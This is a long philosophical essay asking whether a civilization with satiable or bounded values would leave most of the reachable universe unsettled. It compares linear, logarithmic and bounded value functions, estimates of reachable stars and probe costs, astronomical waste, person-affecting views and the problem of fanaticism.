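# Satiable and Unbounded Values: Would a Civilization with Limited Wants Leave Most of the Universe Alone?

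## What satiable, bounded and linear values are, and how much there is to claim

Some values are satiable, which means that a limited amount of resources meets them fully or almost fully. Someone who wants enough to eat, for example, has little use for a second dinner. Philosophers call a value linear if twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. The difference becomes very large for a civilization that can travel between the stars, because it has to decide how many stars to take. The answer matters to philosophers who write about the far future and to researchers who wonder why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations.

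Suppose two civilizations have the same technology. One, the comfortable civilization, wants a good life for its members. Its ideal is close to the "common-sense utopia" described in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and there is little suffering among animals or other beings. The other, the maximizing civilization, wants as much good as possible, wherever it can bring it about.

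A single star would take the comfortable civilization a long way towards its ideal. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the Sun's output at about 4×10²⁶ watts and the power humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts. If a hundred billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have some 300 times the power that all of humanity controls today. The maximizing civilization would still want more stars. The comfortable civilization might stop at one, or not much further out, and leave the rest of the universe alone, but that depends partly on what "enough" means, and the word covers several different things.

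### Three shapes of value

Let R be the resources a civilization controls, counted in stars, and let a value function give the most value the civilization can get from each amount.

Value is linear when it equals R, or a fixed multiple of R, so the billionth star adds exactly as much as the first. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who could be created. This view leads naturally to linear value, because a happy planet adds the same amount to the sum whatever exists elsewhere.

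Value is concave when each further star adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. A concave function can still grow without limit. For example, log₁₀(1 + R) increases by roughly one each time the civilization multiplies its stars by ten.

Value is bounded when it has a ceiling that no amount of resources can exceed. For example, if R is the amount of resources, R/(R + 1) approaches 1 as R grows but never reaches it.

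| Value function | One star | 10¹¹ stars (a large galaxy) | 10²⁰ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 1 | 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ |
| Concave, unbounded: log₁₀(1 + R) | 0.30 | 11 | 20 |
| Bounded: R/(R + 1) | 0.5 | 0.99999999999 | 0.99999999999999999999 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. Each function has its own arbitrary unit, so the 20 in the middle row can't be compared with the 1 that the bottom row approaches. The numbers get their meaning from comparisons of gambles. By the definition Moorhouse and MacAskill use, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the lesser one.

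Suppose a civilization holds one galaxy of 10¹¹ stars and may stake it on a gamble that yields either 10²⁰ stars or nothing. With linear value, it should accept if the chance of winning is above one in a billion. With logarithmic value, the chance must be above 55%. With R/(R + 1), it must be above 99.999999999%, because the galaxy already provides all but a hundred-billionth of the maximum possible value. Many people find the linear answer alarming. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the general pattern in which a tiny chance of a large enough gain is preferred to any certain good, and the wish to avoid it is one of the main reasons for taking bounded value seriously.

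The 1 in R/(R + 1) is a choice. It means that the civilization has half of everything worth having once it has a single star. With 10²⁰ in place of the 1, the function still has a ceiling, but one galaxy gives about a billionth of it and 10²⁰ stars give half. Well below that size the function is very nearly a straight line, and a civilization guided by it would behave much like a linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about moral views, that a ceiling changes conduct only if it is low enough for the accessible universe to bring a civilization near it. It also matters whether the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole or only to the difference that one civilization makes to it.

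Even with the low ceiling, R/(R + 1) never stops rising. To a civilization with 10¹¹ stars, the next one is worth about 10⁻²², which is still more than zero. The graph of a want that can be met completely is flat from some point on. Past that point another star adds exactly nothing, so the slightest effort or inconvenience is a reason to leave it where it is. A civilization that would still gain 10⁻²² has to consider how much taking the star requires, and whether that uses up something it values more steeply than stars.

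### Wants, ceilings and caution

Discussions of "limited" values often run together satiable wants, a ceiling on moral value and an aversion to risk.

Whether wants are satiable depends on what a particular person or group desires. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a paper about governing a world in which AI greatly exceeds human abilities, describes "resource-satiable values", which a rich enough society could satisfy almost completely with a small share of its income. Its example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment, paid for with 5% of world output. To fund this for the 2018 population, the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2018 size (about six doublings). How quickly human wants actually level off is a disputed empirical question.

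A ceiling on moral value is a claim about what is good, which is a separate matter from how much anyone wants. A total utilitarian may have satiable wants, needing only a room and some books for herself, and still hold a linear moral view on which every unused star is a loss. Conversely, a ruler may believe that moral value reaches its maximum at a few billion good lives and still want more territory than his rival.

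Risk aversion in resources means preferring a certain modest amount to a gamble with an equal or higher average. Bostrom and colleagues give an example about power, in which most people would much rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options average one life, so they are equally good under linear value. On the logarithm, the sure thing scores 0.30 and the gamble 0.10; on R/(R + 1), they score 0.5 and 0.09.

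Preferences over gambles define the value function, so a value function that is concave in resources is the same thing as risk aversion about resources. A rising function with an upper bound must eventually flatten, so an agent with bounded values will turn down large gambles at some scale. But a risk-averse agent need not have bounded values. A civilization with logarithmic value would refuse to stake its galaxy on an even chance of 10²⁰ stars, yet it would gladly accept a second galaxy if it could do so without giving anything up. Risk aversion is therefore poor evidence that a civilization would be willing to stop expanding.

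### Scope, presence and use

The shape of a value function is independent of its scope, which is the region the value concerns: one life, one planet, or everywhere. "Our people should live well" has a narrow scope, and a civilization can pursue it with complete devotion without caring what happens around other stars. "Lives should go well" applies everywhere. The wish that one's home planet hold as much life as possible is linear up to the planet's capacity but does not concern any other planet. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmental views would keep most of the accessible cosmos as a nature preserve forever, a goal that applies everywhere but requires almost nothing to happen there.

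Scope can also depend on whether the parts of a civilization need each other. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but they note that cosmic expansion will eventually cut distant settlements off from one another. Settlements beyond the home supercluster (the huge group of galaxy clusters around one's own) are therefore worth much less to a civilization that values knowledge shared by all its parts, but not to one that values the happiness or beauty found in each place. Ord's figures show how much the need for contact could reduce scope. A traveller leaving today at light speed could get home from at most half the maximum reachable distance, and a sphere of that radius holds about 2 billion galaxies, compared with 20 billion in the full one.

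"Leaving the stars alone" is also ambiguous, because a civilization can keep probes or outposts in a place without consuming its matter and energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, imagine a ruling group that has no desire to exploit the universe but sends "police probes" everywhere so that no breakaway faction can get there first. The probes would sit unobtrusively and prevent unauthorized changes. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilization that takes control of a large volume and then stays almost entirely passive for an immense time, because it expects to get more out of its resources later. In both cases nearly every star would go on shining as before, and an astronomer in another galaxy would be unlikely to notice anything. Whether such a civilization has left the universe alone depends on whether that means not consuming it or not controlling it.

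### How much there is to claim

Most of the visible universe is permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves today will never reach the more distant galaxies. Ord puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. The region inside it, which he calls the affectable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. His count of 20 billion starts from an estimate by Conselice and colleagues of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube of space a million light years on a side. Multiplying that density by the region's volume gives about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Those galaxies hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

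Bostrom and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Sandberg, give a much smaller, non-overlapping range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. Armstrong and Sandberg counted galaxies, and found that probes could reach 116 million if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. If each galaxy had as many stars as their figure for the Milky Way, 2.5×10¹¹, the total would be about 3×10¹⁹ to 10²¹ stars, so the range in Bostrom and colleagues is cautious even compared with its source.

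Two further choices explain most of the gap between 4 billion galaxies and Ord's 20 billion. First, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so they slow down as space expands and cover less distance, while Ord's limit is how far light can reach. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg took their density of galaxies from *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005), which estimated 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. Ord's density implies 400 billion galaxies of all sizes.

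These disagreements hardly matter for the comparison between the comfortable and the maximizing civilization. A civilization with linear values has reason to take every star, whether there are 10¹⁸ or 10²³, while one whose wants can be met by a single star has enough in either case. The exact number would matter to a civilization whose ceiling lay somewhere in that range.

Speed affects the total more than the details of counting do. Reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance covered, so a civilization limited to 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the galaxies, some 20 million. Delay matters little in proportion, because the roughly three galaxies that become unreachable each year are only one part in 5 billion of the total. The loss is still large in absolute terms, and larger for those who count the lives that could have been lived there. Ord calculates that waiting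 50 million years would lose about 1% of the total, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

Stars are also only a rough unit for resources. Ord points out that dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so a civilization that could do this could get far more out of each star than its light. All these limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration keeps a constant density. The measurements Ord relies on fit that assumption to within about 10%, but he leaves the question open, and if the expansion stopped accelerating, the boundary might not exist.

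### What it costs to launch the probes

The standard proposal in this literature for spreading through space is the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a small uncrewed machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The sender therefore has to build only the first generation.

Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what that first generation would take. They separated the replicator, the part that has to arrive, from the probe, which also carries the rocket for slowing down. They assumed a replicator mass of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn already builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tons, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that relied on very conservative technology.

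To get the energy, they proposed taking apart Mercury and turning half of it into a swarm of thin solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining for later ones, and on their assumptions this feedback would finish the job in about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies. The probes would use rockets only to brake, because a rocket that has to speed itself up burns most of its fuel carrying the rest. Each galaxy would get two probes at the slower speeds and forty at 99% of light speed, where a grain of dust can destroy an unshielded probe.

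| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies targeted | Sun's output needed, 30 g replicator | Sun's output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

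The energy in the probes is between 10²⁹ and 1.4×10³⁰ joules, depending on the design. The times assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that the launchers waste half of it. The six hours in the paper's title are how long the Sun's entire output would take to power the fusion design, which needs the most energy of the three. The fusion fleet would also be the heaviest, at about 23 billion tons, compared with Mercury's 3.3×10²⁰ tons. On arrival, each replicator would build its own collectors and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star in the galaxy.

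These calculations concern machines that do not exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that engineers will one day do deliberately whatever nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. They named the density of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets as the weakest points, and the results depend exponentially on both. For the fastest probes, ten times as much dust would raise the number needed per galaxy from about 31 to more than 10¹⁴, which rules that design out. Lower rocket efficiency does less damage. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket multiplies the launch mass by about 300, by the same equation, and the half hour of sunlight needed becomes a little under a week.

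The energy needed to claim each galaxy is the most relevant figure for satiable values. In the fusion design it is about 28 microseconds of the Sun's output, or some ten years of humanity's present power use at the launcher. A civilization that had built the collectors for other reasons would hardly notice using that much. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar situation on a smaller scale. In a poor economy, a planner who cares only slightly about animal welfare will permit factory farming because the alternative costs too much. In a sufficiently rich one, she will forbid it however little she cares, as long as she cares at all. Similarly, a civilization with a star's worth of power might claim a galaxy out of faint curiosity about what is there, or mild worry about who else might get there first. A faint distaste for the whole enterprise could equally well prevent it, if one more galaxy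 offered the civilization nothing else it wanted.

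## The view that every reachable star matters

To a civilization with linear values, the last star within reach is worth as much as the first. The best-known argument for caring on that scale is *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates how many lives humanity forgoes while the stars around it remain unsettled. The paper also explains why a total utilitarian who accepts the estimate should not prioritize settling them quickly.

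### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star supports ten billion people, the supercluster holds 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, there are 10²³ lives every hundred years, or about 30 trillion a second. Bostrom cautiously puts the loss at over ten trillion potential lives for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster.

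Those are people with biological bodies, but Bostrom also considers minds that run on computers. He assumes a civilization could get 10⁴² operations per second out of a star and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. Each star would then support 10²⁵ minds, and a century's delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

The comfortable civilization's hundred billion people are a trillionth of the population in the smaller of these estimates. The supercluster is a tiny part of what a civilization could reach. At ten billion people per star, the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars in Ord's affectable universe would hold 10³¹ to 10³³ people at once.

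The per-second figure treats starlight as the resource, since light that nobody captures is lost for good. A civilization that could use the mass of stars would lose much less by waiting, because stars radiate away so little of it, but the total at stake would be no smaller.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety, meaning the probability that settlement happens at all, than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that a cautious policy might cause are much shorter. Suppose that settlement, once under way, would go on for a billion years. A ten-million-year delay would then lose 1% of its value, and raising the chance that it ever happens by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Bostrom therefore estimates that a one-point reduction in existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently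 ruins humanity's prospects, is worth a delay of over ten million years.

Ord's figures support even more patience, because a delay of 50 million years would put only about 1% of reachable galaxies out of reach. Pablo (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, estimates that waiting one more decade would lose perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, which is about the share of galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach in that time.

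The comparison so far is only between safety and speed. Whether reducing extinction risk also beats every other way of improving the future is still disputed. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it does not in standard population models.

A civilization that maximizes linear values can therefore stay quiet for a long time. If it spent 10,000 years at home checking its plans and probes, it would lose about two-millionths of the galaxies within its reach. An astronomer who found it during that period could not conclude from its inactivity that its wants were satisfied.

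### Why total utilitarianism demands scale

Total utilitarianism is an additive theory. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains that such a theory treats the value of a state of affairs as the sum of what each valuable thing in it contributes independently. If a good life contains wellbeing w, each star supports k such lives, and there are R stars, the total value is k × w × R, which is proportional to R.

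Other additive theories also give a straight line. On a critical-level view, a life's value is its wellbeing minus some positive level c, so the total is k × (w − c) × R. If w is above c, the slope is lower, but each star still adds the same amount.

Additive theories are separable, meaning that the value of lives in one place does not depend on lives elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, at large enough scales, only linear views have this property. When deciding whether to settle a star, a planner with linear values can ignore every other star, except where events there would affect this one.

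An average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, can't tell whether settling a star would be an improvement without knowing how happy everyone else is, including people in galaxies she will never hear from and people who died long ago. If everyone is already as happy as anyone can be, another star full of equally happy people adds nothing, so she would do nothing wrong by ending her expansion.

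But average utilitarianism has an awkward consequence of its own, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Suppose there are 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to about 9.9, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. An average utilitarian must prefer adding the one miserable person to adding the hundred happy ones.

The view that every reachable star matters also requires neutrality about time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, assume that when something happens does not affect its moral importance. Someone who instead counts each year's wellbeing as 1% less important than the previous year's gives wellbeing 10,000 years from now about 2×10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of wellbeing today. Even if a civilization could somehow settle 10²³ stars by then, with ten billion people around each, all of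 them together would count for less than one good life today.

Neutrality and addition are not enough to show that every reachable star matters, because someone could accept both and add up only the wellbeing of people who already exist. Total utilitarians also hold that creating a good life is itself good. If so, leaving a planetary system empty is a missed opportunity. Much of the opposition to the view is directed at this claim about creating lives.

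### One part in 20 billion

Moorhouse and MacAskill work out how demanding linear value is. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, which is roughly the future humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. They assume that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. So a one-in-ten-billion chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as a guarantee of the ideal Milky Way society, which is a clear case of fanaticism.

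The people of that Milky Way would probably notice nothing wrong, because the emptiness of the other galaxies would make none of them worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that a lack of scale can therefore be a moral failing that most people have no desire to correct. If the linear view is right, a civilization is unlikely to find that out by asking its members whether they are content.

On this view, how a civilization uses its galaxies matters as well as how many it reaches. If each parcel of resources contributes independently, then some arrangement of matter and energy must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They also think the value of different uses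 is fat-tailed, so a few uses are worth many times more than almost all the others. In that case, a civilization that spreads everywhere but picks a merely pleasant use for its galaxies still misses nearly all the value it could have created.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence for the fat tail is suggestive. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all follow fat-tailed distributions. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second, though a survey of human memories is weak evidence about what engineered minds could feel. Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that needs less evidence. They argue that uncertainty about the fat tail has much the same effect as the fat tail itself. If there is a one-in-ten chance that some arrangement is a thousand times better than an ordinary happy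 life on the same resources, its expected value is at least a hundred times that of the ordinary life.

If the ceiling on value were low enough, a civilization could make up for using its resources badly by using more of them. A civilization with linear values can't do this once it is using everything it can reach. If it settled all 20 billion galaxies and got 1% of the possible value out of each, it would do no better than one that used 200 million galaxies perfectly and left the rest unused.

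Which use is best depends on questions that philosophers have not settled. If only pleasure matters, the best use may be machines that do nothing but feel bliss. If wellbeing also requires friendship, knowledge or achievement, the same machines may be almost worthless. On the total view, the best use might even be an enormous number of people with fairly modest lives. The same reasoning leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population with wonderful lives. Gottlieb does not think this conclusion refutes the total view. He doubts that intuitions about such cases are trustworthy, and he points to theorems showing that every population axiology, or theory for ranking populations, violates some compelling intuition.

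### Why the total is finite

The formula k × w × R has no upper limit, but physics limits R. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value any decision can affect is finite, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. One limit is the size of the reachable region, whose edge they put at 14.5 billion light years. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion, which gives a region with about 50% more volume, but still a finite one.

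Time is another limit. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could go on forever by hibernating for increasingly long periods as the universe cooled. This requires temperatures to fall indefinitely, but accelerating expansion leaves a faint background heat that never goes away. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, concluded that eternal material life is implausible in any universe.

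A region of given size and energy can also store only a limited amount of information, which by one bound is about 8×10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. If minds are physical, they can therefore distinguish only a finite number of states, and rank only a finite number as better or worse. This applies even to preferences that seem infinite. Sandberg and Manheim imagine someone who would not give up a human life for any number of bananas. The Milky Way contains enough matter for only 2×10⁴³ bananas, so valuing a life at one banana more than that represents the preference exactly.

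The same physics limits how fast a maximizing civilization could grow. Even if it expanded at light speed, its matter would grow with the cube of the time elapsed, and any steady compound rate eventually overtakes a cube. At 2% a year, an economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size after 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that if humanity invested the most it could today and after 100,000 years had the entire Milky Way in plutonium, valued at recent prices, the annual return would be 0.075%.

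The finite total matters to the linear view because one galaxy and ten billion galaxies would both be exactly zero per cent of an infinite total. Sandberg and Manheim admit that any nonzero probability of physics that permits infinite value makes the expected total infinite as well. One of their replies is that the usual arguments for being neutral about risk lose their force when the gamble is a single question about the laws of nature. The reply is reasonable, but a civilization that adopts it gives up neutrality about risk, which is part of the linear view.

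### People who might never exist

On a strict person-affecting view, leaving a galaxy unsettled harms no one. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and things could not have gone better for a person who never exists. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's version of the argument. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. If this is right, the comfortable civilization has no reason to regret leaving the stars unsettled.

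Gottlieb gives an example that makes the strict view hard to accept. In one outcome, ten people suffer from severe nausea. In another, ten different people exist and only five are ill. Nobody is better off in the second outcome, because nobody exists in both, yet the second seems better. The example shows that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, though not that adding people is good, since both outcomes contain ten people.

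A more damaging problem appears when the number of people varies. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a very good life. If adding a happy person is neutral, meaning that it leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both outcomes with the child are as good as the one without, and so as good as each other. But the very good life is plainly better for the child. A defender of neutrality can consistently answer that outcomes with and without the child are not comparable at all. A civilization that leaves its galaxies empty would then still do no worse than one that fills them.

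Gottlieb prefers a moderate view to the strict one, on which creating good lives has some value, but less than improving the lives of people who exist anyway. On the moderate view, future people again outweigh the living because there could be so many of them. A 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people per century, gives 10¹⁵ expected future people. If each counts for a thousandth of a living person, together they count for as much as a trillion living people, more than a hundred times the number now alive. The objection therefore supports leaving the stars alone only if possible people count for nothing, or very nearly nothing.

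If possible people don't count, safety also no longer always comes before speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when humanity should build AI that far exceeds human abilities if only people now alive matter. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if the technology works and lets medicine keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is typically a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. A total utilitarian, who also counts possible people, would wait millions of years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

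### Better outcomes and duties

Someone can agree that a larger future is better but deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, draws this distinction, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. The paper makes one claim about value, that effects on the far future matter most to how good an action is, and a separate claim about what people should do. For an act utilitarian, the second claim follows from the first, because the right act is whichever has the best consequences. Under most other moral theories, someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

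Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that even Greaves and MacAskill's version of the claim about duty applies only to decisions where the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint (such as a prohibition on killing) stands in the way, and people's permission to favour their own lives and projects counts for comparatively little. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes create a duty, even under these conditions.

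A civilization with a star's worth of power has only a weak case for putting its own projects ahead of settling a galaxy, because on Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates claiming one would require almost no sacrifice from its members. Side-constraints could matter more. If the galaxy already has inhabitants who want to be left alone, a duty not to take their home could outweigh the value of any number of additional happy settlers. Gottlieb likewise holds that we ought to settle space if that leads to better lives overall, but only after accounting for such constraints.

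### The paperclip maximizer

Linear values can be about anything. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It adds up paperclips as a total utilitarian adds up wellbeing, and each one counts the same wherever it is and whatever exists elsewhere. It would have reason to send the same probes to the same galaxies as a total utilitarian, and it would also accept millions of years of delay for one more percentage point of safety. A total utilitarian would consider the resulting universe worth nothing, or less than nothing if the AI destroyed happy worlds to make it.

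Sandberg and Manheim mention a stranger case, a misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) that aims only to maximize the number in its memory that records its success. If it turned the Milky Way into storage, it could write down a number with about 3×10¹³³ digits. The value it gets from resources grows faster than linearly, because each additional bit doubles the largest number it can store. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such values very implausible as a moral view, but an engineer could still accidentally build a machine that pursues them.

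## The view that a satisfied civilization would leave most stars alone

A civilization with satiable wants could meet them long before it ran out of stars, and doing so might take only a small share of its output. In a basic-income example from Bostrom and colleagues, paying everyone $40,000 a year takes 5% of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the payments would total about $300 trillion a year, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is roughly 50 to 75 times output in 2017, which was $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, or $81 trillion at market exchange rates.

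Over the past century, world output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. At that rate, the six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues think the doublings could come much sooner. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

The comfortable civilization has a hundred billion members. To pay each of them $40,000 from 5% of its output, it would need an economy about a thousand times the size of the world's in 2017. If its energy use grew in proportion, it would run on about 10¹⁶ watts, or three parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's power output.

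Bostrom and colleagues conclude that such an economy could almost fully satisfy many values that have diminishing returns, at least over a reasonable range of spending. The range matters because $40,000 a year would not satisfy someone who wants a private moon. Bostrom and colleagues use the calculation, which covers only 5% of output, to argue that even weakly held values should get a small share of a very rich world's resources. How people would use the other 95% depends on what else they want.

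### A utopia around one star

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia whose people are happy and free and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. The outlook behind this utopia, which they call "easygoing liberalism", holds that it doesn't matter much which lives people choose as long as they can live as they want, so abundance and freedom are enough for a future that achieves most of what is possible. When they compare the utopia with cosmic futures, they treat it as confined to the solar system.

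Many people would find this close to ideal, because most of what they want for themselves and their children is health, company, freedom and time. None of these requires a second star, and settling another galaxy would do little for anyone who already had them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill present this appeal as an intuition, and they don't trust it. People tend to think that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then notice what is still missing once they have it. Similarly, when people imagine ideal societies, any great improvement that seems nearly attainable may look like the best possible future. People who lived in that utopia might want a good deal more.

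They also list ways the utopia could go badly wrong without its citizens noticing. It might treat conscious computer minds as property, for example, or ban some of the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. To show how much one flaw can matter, they model the value of a future as the product of several factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores only 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5. A society that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would get 0.07.

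But a civilization could correct almost all of these flaws at home. If it discovered it was mistreating its computer minds, it would gain far more by freeing them than by settling another star, and settling the star first might only spread the mistreatment. The case for staying small is therefore stronger than it first appears, because the utopia doesn't have to be perfect as long as its remaining problems are local. The exception is the objection that the utopia is too small. If scale is one of the factors, and is measured by the share of reachable stars in use, a society around one star scores about 10⁻²² however well it does on the other factors.

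### Betting the utopia on the stars

The objection to linear value is clearest when the utopia's survival is at stake in a gamble. Suppose its people can toss a coin that gives them slightly more than twice as many stars on heads, all used equally well, and drives them extinct on tails. If value is linear in the number of stars, they should accept, because the expected number of stars is slightly more than they have now. If they win and get the same offer again, they should accept again. To get from one star to 10²², a number in the middle of Ord's range for the reachable universe, they would need about 73 wins in a row, and the chance of that is about one in 10²².

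Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Suppose the utopia uses one star and the near-best future uses 10²¹ to 10²³ stars equally well. If value is linear in the number of stars used, the gamble has 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ times the expected value of the guarantee. Most people would probably think it insane to take the gamble.

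But if preferences over gambles define value, refusing this one implies only that the utopia is worth at least 0.001% of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the best future's value, so someone who thinks the utopia is near-best must also prefer it to a 90% chance of the best cosmic future and a 10% chance of extinction. That preference is reasonable, but it's much less obvious that most people share it.

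People might also refuse the gamble because losing would kill everyone alive. Someone who cared only about people who already exist would refuse it whatever she thought of extra galaxies. So a refusal doesn't show how quickly additional stars lose their value. A better test would be to ask what the people of a safe utopia would give up to create a billion more like it elsewhere.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller good for certain. Russell illustrates this with Bostrom's argument about space settlement. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, reducing existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ is better than directly saving a hundred thousand lives, although sacrificing those lives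 would almost certainly achieve nothing.

Logarithmic value, like linear value, is fanatical by this definition because it grows without limit, but only enormous prizes make long shots worthwhile. If R stars are worth log₁₀(1 + R), one star is worth 0.30, and a 0.001% chance of a prize is better than keeping that star only if the prize is more than about 10³⁰¹⁰³ stars. The reachable universe has at most about 10²³ stars, so a civilization with logarithmic value would be fanatical in theory, but no available prize would be large enough to tempt it at those odds.

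### The cost of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting fanaticism also has serious costs. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each one looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

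Every theory is of at least one of three kinds. On a reckless theory, which is Beckstead and Thomas's term for a fanatical one, each ticket is better than the one before it and the last is better than the first. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. On the third kind of theory, betterness is not transitive, so each ticket can be better than the one before it although the last is not better than the first.

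A civilization that treats one star as nearly all it could ever want is timid. Under expected value theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, a theory is timid exactly when value has an upper limit. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough, since a logarithmic value function is risk-averse but has no upper limit. Discounting very small probabilities is another way to be timid, but the simplest version, which gives no weight to any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, fails when there are many possible outcomes. If a happy decade could unfold in a billion slightly different ways, each one may fall below the threshold, and the decade would then get no weight at all.

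Timidity can conflict with judgments that are hard to give up. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Under new rules, a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and reducing the number saved by the faulty win by one, the faulty win saves nobody and the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory may say that this is no better than the original ticket. If so, it has to reject at least one of the changes, and so prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one more person to a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

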